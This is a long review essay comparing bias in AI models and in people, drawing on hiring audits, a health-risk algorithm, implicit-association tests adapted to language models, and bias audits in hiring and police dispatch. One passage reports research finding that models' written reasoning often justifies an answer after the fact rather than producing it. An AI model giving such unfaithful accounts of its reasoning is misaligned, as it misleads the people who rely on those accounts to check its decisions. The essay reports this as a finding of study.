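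Kelly argues that when two people disagree, good evidence that one is biased gives the other a strong reason to discount his arguments. But if each has equally good evidence of the other's bias, it seems that both should become less confident. Kelly replies that the person who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to stay confident. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the example of Truenorth, a man with an inborn sense of direction and no evidence that he has it. Blindfolded and spun round, he points north ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him the results. The reviewer argues that Truenorth is more reliable than someone who guesses correctly, but no more rational in believing that he is right.

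Even if Kelly is right about rationality, his reply gives little practical help to people who can't tell which of them is unbiased. He also speculates that "the rich get richer", meaning that people with accurate views on a subject tend to judge other people and sources accurately, which improves their views further, while people with biased views choose worse sources and become more biased. If so, the chatbot users who most need to correct for a slanted answer are the least likely to do it well, and they may discount a fair answer instead.

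### People deciding with a biased model

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite that figure in *No Thoughts Just AI*, where they tested how well such a reviewer resists racial bias.

The researchers recruited Americans online and obtained usable data from 528 of them, covering 1,526 hiring decisions for 16 occupations. In each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and they excluded any decision in which a participant chose him. In every remaining decision, the participant therefore chose two candidates from one racial group and one from the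 other.

Participants made their first decision without AI. They then received three sets of simulated recommendations in random order, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For the moderate set, the researchers either copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates in a simulation. In the severe set, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

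These are the results for the well-paid occupations, such as construction manager:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

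Participants in the study departed from the AI's recommendations by a statistically significant amount only when the bias was severe, and even then they went along with the AI in about 85 to 91% of decisions, counting both well-paid and badly paid jobs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore overstate the resistance when they summarise the study by saying that participants pushed back only when the bias was extreme. Some of the difference between severe and moderate bias may also come from the measure. When every recommendation favours the same group, any independent choice lowers the match, whereas under moderate bias independent choices in opposite directions can cancel out.

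The participants were not necessarily careless. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so using the AI to break a tie was reasonable in any single case. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations, far too little to reveal a 74% lean. A recruiter who used the same system for months and kept count of its recommendations would have a better chance of noticing the lean.

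In an exploratory analysis, participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still influenced by them in some cases. When the AI was severely biased in line with the usual stereotypes, recommending white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones, these participants' choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points on average. When the severe bias ran against the stereotypes, their choices shifted by 49 points. This suggests that people can discount a bias they expect and still miss an unfamiliar one. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

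### When people rely on AI advice

*AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) discusses automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine and overlook evidence that it is failing. In simulated fire evacuations at Georgia Tech, participants followed a robot that had already led them the wrong way. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in a study of public-sector decisions, and in other experiments people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate overall than people were.

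*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People can therefore trust an algorithm too much or too little, depending on the setting, and neither tendency is a response to bias itself. An obvious mistake makes people less willing to use an algorithm, but bias towards one group rarely looks like a mistake in any single case.

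Poama and Fosch-Villaronga suggest that, if human oversight is robust, efforts against AI bias should concentrate on how people rely on AI, because a biased model does less harm when nobody defers to it. The hiring experiment suggests that robust oversight is hard to achieve. Even participants who had hired people before were not clearly better at resisting the AI.

### How bias passes from AI to people

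A biased adviser can also change how people judge when they work alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants and compared the influence of AI with that of other people.

In the first experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these judgments, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because the judgments were noisy. When a picture gives few usable clues, the best way to predict a person's answer is to choose whichever answer is more common. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad",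 it gave that answer every time.

Another 50 people then did the task. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% at the start to 61% in the last block of trials. In a parallel version, 50 people studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces. A further 50 people saw that group's answers and developed no significant bias. People changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person.

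The AI's answers were more biased than the human ones, so this doesn't prove that people absorb an equal bias more readily from an AI than from a person. The researchers also tested two groups with the source mislabelled. Participants who saw the AI's answers labelled as a person's reached 55% by the end, and those who saw human answers labelled as an AI's reached nearly the same figure. Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to matter.

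A second experiment tested whether people notice such influence. Alongside three algorithms, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm was accurate, a biased one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and a noisy one was equally far off but erred in both directions. Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high at first and 2.7 points too high while they worked with the biased algorithm. The noisy algorithm produced no significant bias, and the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

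The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. In a study with 100 participants, people chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs. Those who saw the generated pictures chose a white man 38% of the time afterward, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. Nobody saw ordinary stock photographs, so the study can't show whether AI pictures influence people more than human ones do. It is also unknown how long any of these effects last.

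The roofer's customer can protect herself because she expects a bias and knows its direction. Most participants in these experiments had no such warning, and those who worked with the biased dot algorithm underestimated its effect on them. If ordinary users are in the same position, a model's bias may be harder to manage than a person's even when it is no larger. That would make premise 4 of the argument from human bias doubtful.

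### AI as a mirror

People sometimes recognise bias more easily in an algorithm than in themselves. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. As a co-author explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the nine experiments gave participants relevant details, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant cue, such as a photograph that revealed a driver's age or a name that suggested a host's race.

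The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and asked how much a named cue had influenced them. Participants saw more bias in ratings labeled as the algorithm's, even when the ratings were really their own. A cash bonus for matching another participant's assessment didn't remove the difference. Participants saw as much bias in the algorithm as in other people, probably because they judged both by their decisions but judged themselves by what they remembered thinking.

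In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they believed an algorithm had produced the ratings, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

This finding is compatible with the hiring study because the participants here had more information. They saw a summary of many ratings, and the researchers told them which bias to look for. An employer could provide the same help by training a model on its recruiters' past decisions and showing them the pattern, without letting the model choose candidates. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga also see a case for using AI more to monitor human bias and less to make decisions.

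The method's weakness is that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening partly because they can blame the algorithm, even when it learned from them. A recruiter might therefore correct the algorithm's ratings without accepting that they reflect her own judgment, and interview the next applicant as before.

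## Whether bias is easier to find and correct in a model

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has helped measure racial bias twice, first in employers and later in an algorithm used by hospitals. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he argues that the algorithm's bias was easier to find and remove than the employers' bias. If that is true of AI in general, a model's defenders can more plausibly call its bias manageable, but they also have less excuse for leaving any of it in place.

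### The résumé experiment

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience did.

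Stronger qualifications raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for résumés with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with black-sounding names. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Getting these figures took months. The researchers rewrote real job-seekers' résumés, set up telephone lines with voicemail and faxed applications to employers who did not know they were being studied. But they still could not say which employers were biased, because they sent at most four résumés per advertisement and 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the black applicants in 46, which is strong evidence of bias overall, but in any one of the 111 cases the employer might have had another reason.

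Nor did the finding suggest a remedy. Mullainathan notes that training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

### The health algorithm

The second study examined software that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as a telephone line to someone who knows their case. The software gives each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores join the programme. In a lecture, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) describes how he and colleagues compared the scores with patients' later health. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had about 28% more chronic illnesses.

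When the researchers compared the scores with patients' later costs instead, the racial gap disappeared. The developer had built the algorithm to predict spending as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. The scores were therefore heavily biased as a measure of need, even though they predicted cost without bias. The study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

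The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The original algorithm had left black patients in that data with about 48,000 more chronic conditions than white patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the two teams then built a version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Mullainathan said in the lecture that this version reduced the gap by about 84%, which would leave nearly 8,000 more conditions among black patients. Chicago Booth puts the reduction at 86% by one measure.

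This repair was far easier than changing the minds of thousands of hiring managers. But the bias was easy to find only for people who had both the scores and the patients' health records, and Mullainathan says researchers very rarely get such access. By the time his team published, health systems were applying this kind of algorithm to roughly 100 million people.

### The detection argument

Kleinberg and colleagues, who include Mullainathan, build a general argument on this contrast. The developer of a screening algorithm has to choose the outcome it will predict, the information it will use and the past cases it will learn from. If the developer keeps a record of those choices, an investigator can examine them. A manager asked whether she would have interviewed Brendan if his name had been Jamal may not know or may lie, but an investigator with access to the algorithm can change one feature,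 such as the name, and run it again to see whether the result changes.

The choice of which outcome a model predicts is often the most revealing about its bias. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after finding it was biased against women. Judging by news reports, Mullainathan says, the tool predicted what recruiters would do with a résumé, not how well the applicant would do the job. That fact alone would lead an investigator to expect the tool to copy the recruiters' bias. Mullainathan adds that scrapping the tool did nothing to fix the biased hiring process it had learned from.

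A written objective can also make bias easier to correct. In the New York study of pre-trial release, the researchers added a requirement that the algorithm release equal shares of defendants of each race. In their simulation, the algorithm reduced crime or jailing by nearly as much as it did without the requirement. People still have to choose between equal release rates and other measures of fairness, because these can conflict.

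However, changing one feature at a time can miss a lot. Suppose a firm's software never sees race but gives extra points to applicants who live near an office in a mostly white suburb. Changing an applicant's race would not affect the result, but the rule might still disadvantage black applicants for no good reason. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking instead for unjustified disparities, such as members of one group doing worse than similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership. The health study made this kind of comparison, which required a good measure of how sick patients were. Many jobs have no equally good measure of how qualified applicants are.

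### Learning from inconsistent people

Several studies have found that algorithms trained on records of biased human decisions were less biased than the people who made those decisions, although an algorithm might be expected to repeat the bias it learns from. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, offers a mathematical explanation. People are inconsistent as well as biased, so they occasionally choose someone they would usually reject. Like a small accidental experiment, these exceptions give the algorithm evidence of how such people turn out.

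Suppose a firm's screeners repeatedly choose between two applicants, one from an old college and one from a new college, and send their choice to a skills test. Graduates of the new college pass 80% of the time and graduates of the old college 40%, but the screeners prefer the old college. They choose the new college's graduate with probability *q*, usually because of something irrelevant, such as their mood. An engineer then trains an algorithm to predict which applicants will end up with a pass on record. An applicant who never took the test counts the same as one who failed, so the algorithm learns these rates:

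new college: *q* × 0.8

old college: (1 − *q*) × 0.4

From then on, the firm always chooses the applicant with the higher predicted rate.

| How often screeners chose the new college | Predicted rate, new college | Predicted rate, old college | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | Always old |
| 20% | 16% | 32% | Always old |
| 40% | 32% | 24% | Always new |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | Always new |

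If the screeners never choose the new college, the algorithm copies their bias exactly. If they choose it 20% of the time, the algorithm makes the bias worse, because it removes the inconsistency that gave those graduates a chance. If they choose it more than a third of the time, the algorithm reverses their preference. But even at 40%, it underestimates the new college's advantage, predicting a ratio of 4 to 3 when the true ratio is 2 to 1. It gets the ratio right only if the screeners choose at random.

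The wider the gap in pass rates, the less inconsistent the screeners need to be for the algorithm to correct their bias. If the pass rates were 90% for the new college and 10% for the other, the algorithm would favor the new college as long as the screeners had chosen it more than 10% of the time. If the rates were 50% and 45%, the threshold would be about 47%. Cowgill concludes that experts' past decisions may be worse training data than those of less consistent people, even if the experts decide better on average.

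These thresholds depend on treating untested applicants as failures. An engineer who knew which applicants had taken the test could divide the number of passes by the number of tests and recover the true rates from far fewer exceptions. Cowgill accepts that other methods might do better and describes his results as a lower bound. The model also assumes that the exceptions are unrelated to ability. If screeners chose the new college's graduates only when they were unusually impressive in person, the records would overstate the ability of the college's graduates in general.

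"Less biased" here means only that the choices come closer to picking the applicants most likely to succeed. If the two groups were races instead of colleges, an algorithm that always chose applicants from the same group could be accurate on average and still treat individuals unfairly.

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, human inconsistency had the opposite effect and increased the network's bias. The effects differed because their network predicted people's answers, while Cowgill's algorithm predicts whether an applicant will pass a test, a result the screeners' opinions don't affect.

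Language models are closer to Glickman and Sharot's network in this respect, since they learn from what people write and prefer. A model asked who would make the better manager probably hasn't been trained on reliable records of how such choices turned out. Inconsistency in the human opinions it learned from therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased answer.

### Why language models are harder to inspect

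The argument that bias is easier to detect in a model is also weaker for language models. A health algorithm predicts one thing, such as cost, and investigators can ask whether that is the right thing to predict. A language model is also trained on explicit objectives, but investigators can learn almost nothing from "predict the next word" or "give the answer raters prefer" about how the model will compare two job applicants. The training text is too large for anyone to read and is often secret.

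Investigators can still run a language model repeatedly and change one detail each time, but they have to guess which details matter. An auditor who changed only names would have missed the bias that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. As Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarise the study, the models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. But when dialect was the only clue, several widely used models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death.

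### Tests of implicit bias

The gap between the models' statements about African Americans and their judgments of speakers is an example of implicit bias, an association that shapes judgments but contradicts the answers a person or model gives when asked directly. Psychologists often measure it in people with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort faces and words as fast as they can, first with white faces and pleasant words sharing a key, then with black faces and pleasant words sharing it. Most people are faster with the pairing that matches the stereotype.

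Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for eight models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 appeared almost free of bias on direct tests. For example, when it had too little information to tell which of two people had done something, it said so 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels beside each. Suppose a model puts "Julia" beside six words about home and two about work, and "Ben" beside two about home and six about work. Its score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's that do, minus one:

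6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

Pairing words harms nobody by itself, so the researchers also tested decisions. For instance, they had models write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then say who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models again tended to follow the stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked it about one person at a time. Most direct tests may therefore miss bias that appears when a model has to choose between people.

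In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the word-test score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. That figure probably overstates how well the word test predicts ordinary behaviour, because Bai and colleagues put both tasks in the same prompt, and the model may have stayed consistent with the word pairings it had just written. They acknowledge that the decisions closely resembled the word test, and they warn against comparing the model's scores directly with human scores, since the human test measures reaction times. They don't necessarily want a score of zero, because a model that had no information about stereotypes could not detect one in a user's text.

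Logic puzzles avoid one of these difficulties because they have a correct answer. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy write versions of a puzzle that fit a stereotype, contradict it or have nothing to do with it. A model that makes more mistakes when the solution contradicts the stereotype has departed from a norm that nobody disputes. They report that safety measures suppress openly biased answers, but subtler social bias still appears in complex reasoning.

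### Counting reasoning tokens

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of this reasoning in tokens (words and pieces of words) and used it as a rough equivalent of human reaction time. In one version of a task, they told a model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", and asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other, they reversed the rule. Both versions are equally simple, so if a model needs more reasoning for the second, the unfamiliar pairing seems to be harder for it.

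Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens for the counter-stereotypical pairing in at least eight of ten tests. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. The fifth, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the same pattern for flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people, but it used more tokens for the stereotypical pairing in all the tests of race and gender.

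Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training probably explains the reversal. Claude was the model most likely to refuse, and 84% of its refusals came when the instructions matched the stereotype, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instructions contradicted it. Recognising the test doesn't fully explain Claude's results. Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test far more often when the pairing contradicted the stereotype, yet in the race tests it reasoned for longer when the pairing matched.

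Token counts are an indirect measure of bias. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models tend to think for too long when their first guess conflicts with their later reasoning. Extra tokens may therefore reflect a conflict between the instruction and a familiar pattern, which would also explain the results for flowers and insects. Extra tokens don't show that the model would treat Steve unfairly, and the longer reasoning might even help it override the stereotype. The five models date from 2025, and Bai and colleagues' are older, so neither study measures bias in the models that most people use at the end of 2026.

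Reasoning can reduce bias in some cases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models' scores on Bai and colleagues' word test with and without it. Reading the reasoning is a less reliable way to find bias. Mullainathan calls people inscrutable because they construct explanations for their behaviour afterwards, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports signs that models do the same. Models systematically favoured certain answers to different versions of a question, and their written reasoning often seemed to justify an answer rather than lead to it. The study did not establish what caused this.

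### Correcting a language model

The health algorithm's developer could replace cost with a better target, but a language model has no single target to replace. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner training data would help but would not be enough, partly because models tend to exaggerate the biases in their data. They also cite research in which models became biased towards invented groups that could not have been in their training data, even though candidates from each group were equally good.

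Their claim that training on people's preferences leaves hidden bias intact may be too pessimistic. If Lee and Lai are right about Claude, safety training changed its results even on an indirect test. But a reversed result is not necessarily fair, and a developer who corrects a model's result on one test still has to check whether its decisions have improved.

A developer has one clear advantage over an employer trying to reform its staff because it can apply a working correction to every copy of the model at once.

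### A public register

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and colleagues proposed a public register of biases that would cover both hidden and open bias. It would include less familiar biases than those of race and gender, such as judging people's character from their faces, and would show whether a model's successors were improving. Steven Lehr, one of the three people who proposed it, owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning systems but doesn't build language models.

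Independent auditors could run most of the tests through the same interface that customers use, but they would need more access to find out where a bias comes from. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers for copies of each model from successive stages of training, which would show whether a bias came from the original text or from later training on human preferences. They also ask developers to disclose their data sources and keep old models available for testing. Nearly all the research they review came from outsiders who had no access to the models' internal workings or training data, although some other safety evaluators have begun to get deeper access.

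They also want the results to have consequences. A regulator could forbid a new model to be more biased than its predecessor, as energy rules set minimum standards for refrigerators, or tax developers according to how biased and how widely used their models are. Either policy would need a numerical measure of bias, and a score on a word test doesn't show how many job applicants a model would treat unfairly. Developers might also train their models to do well on the published tests without making their ordinary decisions less biased. To prevent this, auditors could keep some tests secret and make them look like everyday requests, just as Bertrand and Mullainathan made their faxed résumés look like real applications.

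## What direct comparisons of human and model bias have found

Finding out whether a model is more biased than people requires giving both a comparable task and judging both by the same norm, which few researchers have done. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) complain that studies tend to call a model's biases "human-like" without measuring how they compare with people's. Human bias is also hard to measure. Bias Barometer's *The difficult problem of understanding the relation between bias in language models* points out that nobody can measure it as precisely as length or weight. Researchers therefore use whatever human figures they can get, from online volunteers, a firm's recruiters or text on the web, and the result depends partly on which figures they choose.

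### A hiring game with invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether models would form stereotypes about fictional groups. The model plays a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one job opening and one new applicant from each village, with no other information about the applicants. It recommends one of them, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for each success. The jobs fall into four types, including one that covers lawyers and bankers and another that covers janitors and dishwashers. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the researchers don't tell the model this.

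The norm here is that an applicant's village should make no difference to the type of job they get. To measure departures from it, the researchers first calculate the entropy of each village's jobs, which is a measure of how evenly they are spread across the four types:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of the village's jobs that are of the first type, and so on. Entropy is 2 if the four shares are equal and 0 if all the jobs are of one type. The stratification index is the average shortfall from 2:

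stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four villages

The score runs from 0, when every village gets an even mix of jobs, to 2, when each village gets only one type. The last column of the table gives one pattern that would produce each score if every village had it, though others would give the same score.

| Who made the choices | Stratification index | A pattern with that score |
|---|---|---|
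| Random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Frontier models of 2025, on average | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment doesn't score 0 because each village gets only about ten jobs, and chance makes such small numbers uneven.

The human players were 200 American online workers from an earlier experiment, reported in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. That paper explains how stereotypes can arise without prejudice. If the first Tufa lawyer does well, a player has a reason to send another Tufa to the next law firm, and never finds out how an Aima would have done. The models seem to have developed stereotypes in the same way, but stratified more than people did. In separate one-round games, their choices scored below the random level, so they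 had no initial stereotypes about the villages. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues still conclude that newer models stratified more than older ones. They suggest that better models act more consistently on what has worked before.

However, any strategy in this game earns 36 points on average, so a model that gives every legal job to the Tufa does as well as one that chooses at random. The result is therefore clear evidence of unequal allocation, which would matter a great deal to an Aima who wanted to be a lawyer, but weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

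Wu and colleagues also tried to test the reasoning, by making each village best at one type of job (90% success) and worst at another (75%). Asked afterwards which village was best at a job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. But 40 rounds contain only about ten openings for each type of job. Even a player who tried all four villages equally would see only two or three hires from each village for each type, far too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from the next-best village's 85%. Doubling the rounds made no significant difference, but five hires from each village would still be too few.

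The most effective remedy was to reward the model for variety. For each hire, the researchers added a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same village already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a type of job earns an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models stratified less than random assignment, and less than people who received the same bonus, although Gemini remained biased. Telling models to be fair helped much less. People were less biased than models under a different set of instructions, so the comparison depends on the instructions given. The bonus also penalises correct choices when groups really do differ in their success rates.

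The game probably exaggerates what would happen with full applications, which contain more than a village name. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

### Algorithms compared with recruiters and judges

Exploration also explains why two algorithms at the same firm could differ more from each other than from the staff. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) used records from a Fortune 500 company choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the algorithms with the company's own recruiters, a more relevant baseline than online volunteers.

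The first algorithm, a conventional one, estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and chose those with the highest estimates. The second, an exploring algorithm, chose applicants by the upper end of the plausible range for that chance. Suppose applicants A and B each have an estimated 20% chance, but the firm has interviewed many people like A and few like B, so the plausible range is 18% to 22% for A and 10% to 30% for B. The exploring algorithm picks B, and the firm learns more about applicants like B from the interview.

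| | Recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did. Someone who had tested only the conventional algorithm might have concluded that algorithms shut out black and Hispanic applicants, while testing only the exploring algorithm would have suggested the opposite. A version of the exploring algorithm without access to race, ethnicity or gender still chose more black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

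The figures in the last row are estimates, because the firm knows the outcome only for people its recruiters interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from similar applicants, and two other methods also favoured the algorithms. Another weakness is that the firm decides whom to hire, so if its interviewers prefer certain groups, an algorithm that predicts their decisions will look accurate partly because it reproduces that preference. It is somewhat reassuring that, among the few employees with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict good work better than a model of the recruiters' choices did.

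The New York study of pre-trial release, which compared an algorithm with the city's judges, has a similar gap in its evidence. Nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have committed a crime if released, so the estimate that the city could jail far fewer people without more crime comes from a simulation. The simulation is good evidence that the judges' predictions could be improved, but it doesn't show what would happen if judges received the algorithm's advice and could ignore it.

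*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2022 study of credit markets by Fuster and others, who found that machine learning could predict more accurately and still widen disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions. A bank would consider this an improvement if it counted only prediction errors, but might not if it compared outcomes across groups.

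### Résumé audits

The best human baseline for hiring comes from field experiments with invented résumés, like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. In the largest recent American experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms.

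Gao and colleagues used the design of that experiment to test 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. The paired applicants differed only in whether their names were distinctively white or black, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for black names. Gao and colleagues note that this exceeds the human gap of 1.6 points, but that gap is adjusted for differences between employers and occupations. Keita and colleagues report that employers in the same experiment contacted applicants with black names 2.1 points less often, and by that figure the model was about as biased as the firms.

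Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. In a parallel test of gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either test. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training probably explains the change, and they call the reversed gaps unfair as well. If the standard is equal treatment, Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured black names by 3 points, missed it by more than the employers, who favoured white names.

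An average gap also hides some of the influence of names. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants in a pair different answers 3,643 times (about 15% of pairs), but most of those differences cancelled out. They count as noise in a comparison of races, yet each time the model turned down one of two people with identical qualifications. Similarly, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) mentions a recent audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and preferences for a certain order rivalled the demographic effects it was meant to measure.

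The employers and the models were also in different situations. A busy employer could ignore an application, whereas the models had to judge one profile at a time and answer in a single word, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the newest OpenAI models. More realistic instructions can produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to a hiring task and found interview rates up to 12 points higher for black and female candidates, which is several times the gap among employers and in the opposite direction.

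The direction of a model's bias can also depend on what it is asked to do. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by about 1% to 3%, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the difference came from wording, because the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions "people manager". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of four models in the recruiter role, but only one of four in the expert role.

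If men in those jobs do earn more, a higher estimate for men may be an accurate forecast and still be unfair to a woman whose employer uses such estimates to set her pay. The researchers didn't ask any recruiters for estimates, so the figures don't show whether recruiters would have done better.

Most of the newest audits lack a direct human comparison. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found little average discrimination against minorities when a model matched freelancers with projects, and explained how to run the experiment with human recruiters. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions* is more useful here because it gives teams of AI recruiters the same selection tasks as real recruiters in Ecuador. It notes that few controlled experiments have directly measured how far human and AI judgments agree.

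### The size of the bias in police dispatch

The amount of bias varies greatly even among models doing the same task. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and had them rate each call's urgency on a five-level scale, from needing no officers to needing an immediate specialised response. The 15 calls came in pairs that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned a suspect's Islamic dress.

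Changing that detail moved the ratings of DeepSeek V3.2, the most biased model, by an average of 0.269 levels, and those of Llama 4 Maverick, the least biased, by 0.033. That is an 8.1-fold difference, so a statement about how biased "AI" is at this task could be wrong by a factor of eight for a particular model. A model with a low score isn't necessarily a good dispatcher, since one that rated every call the same would score zero.

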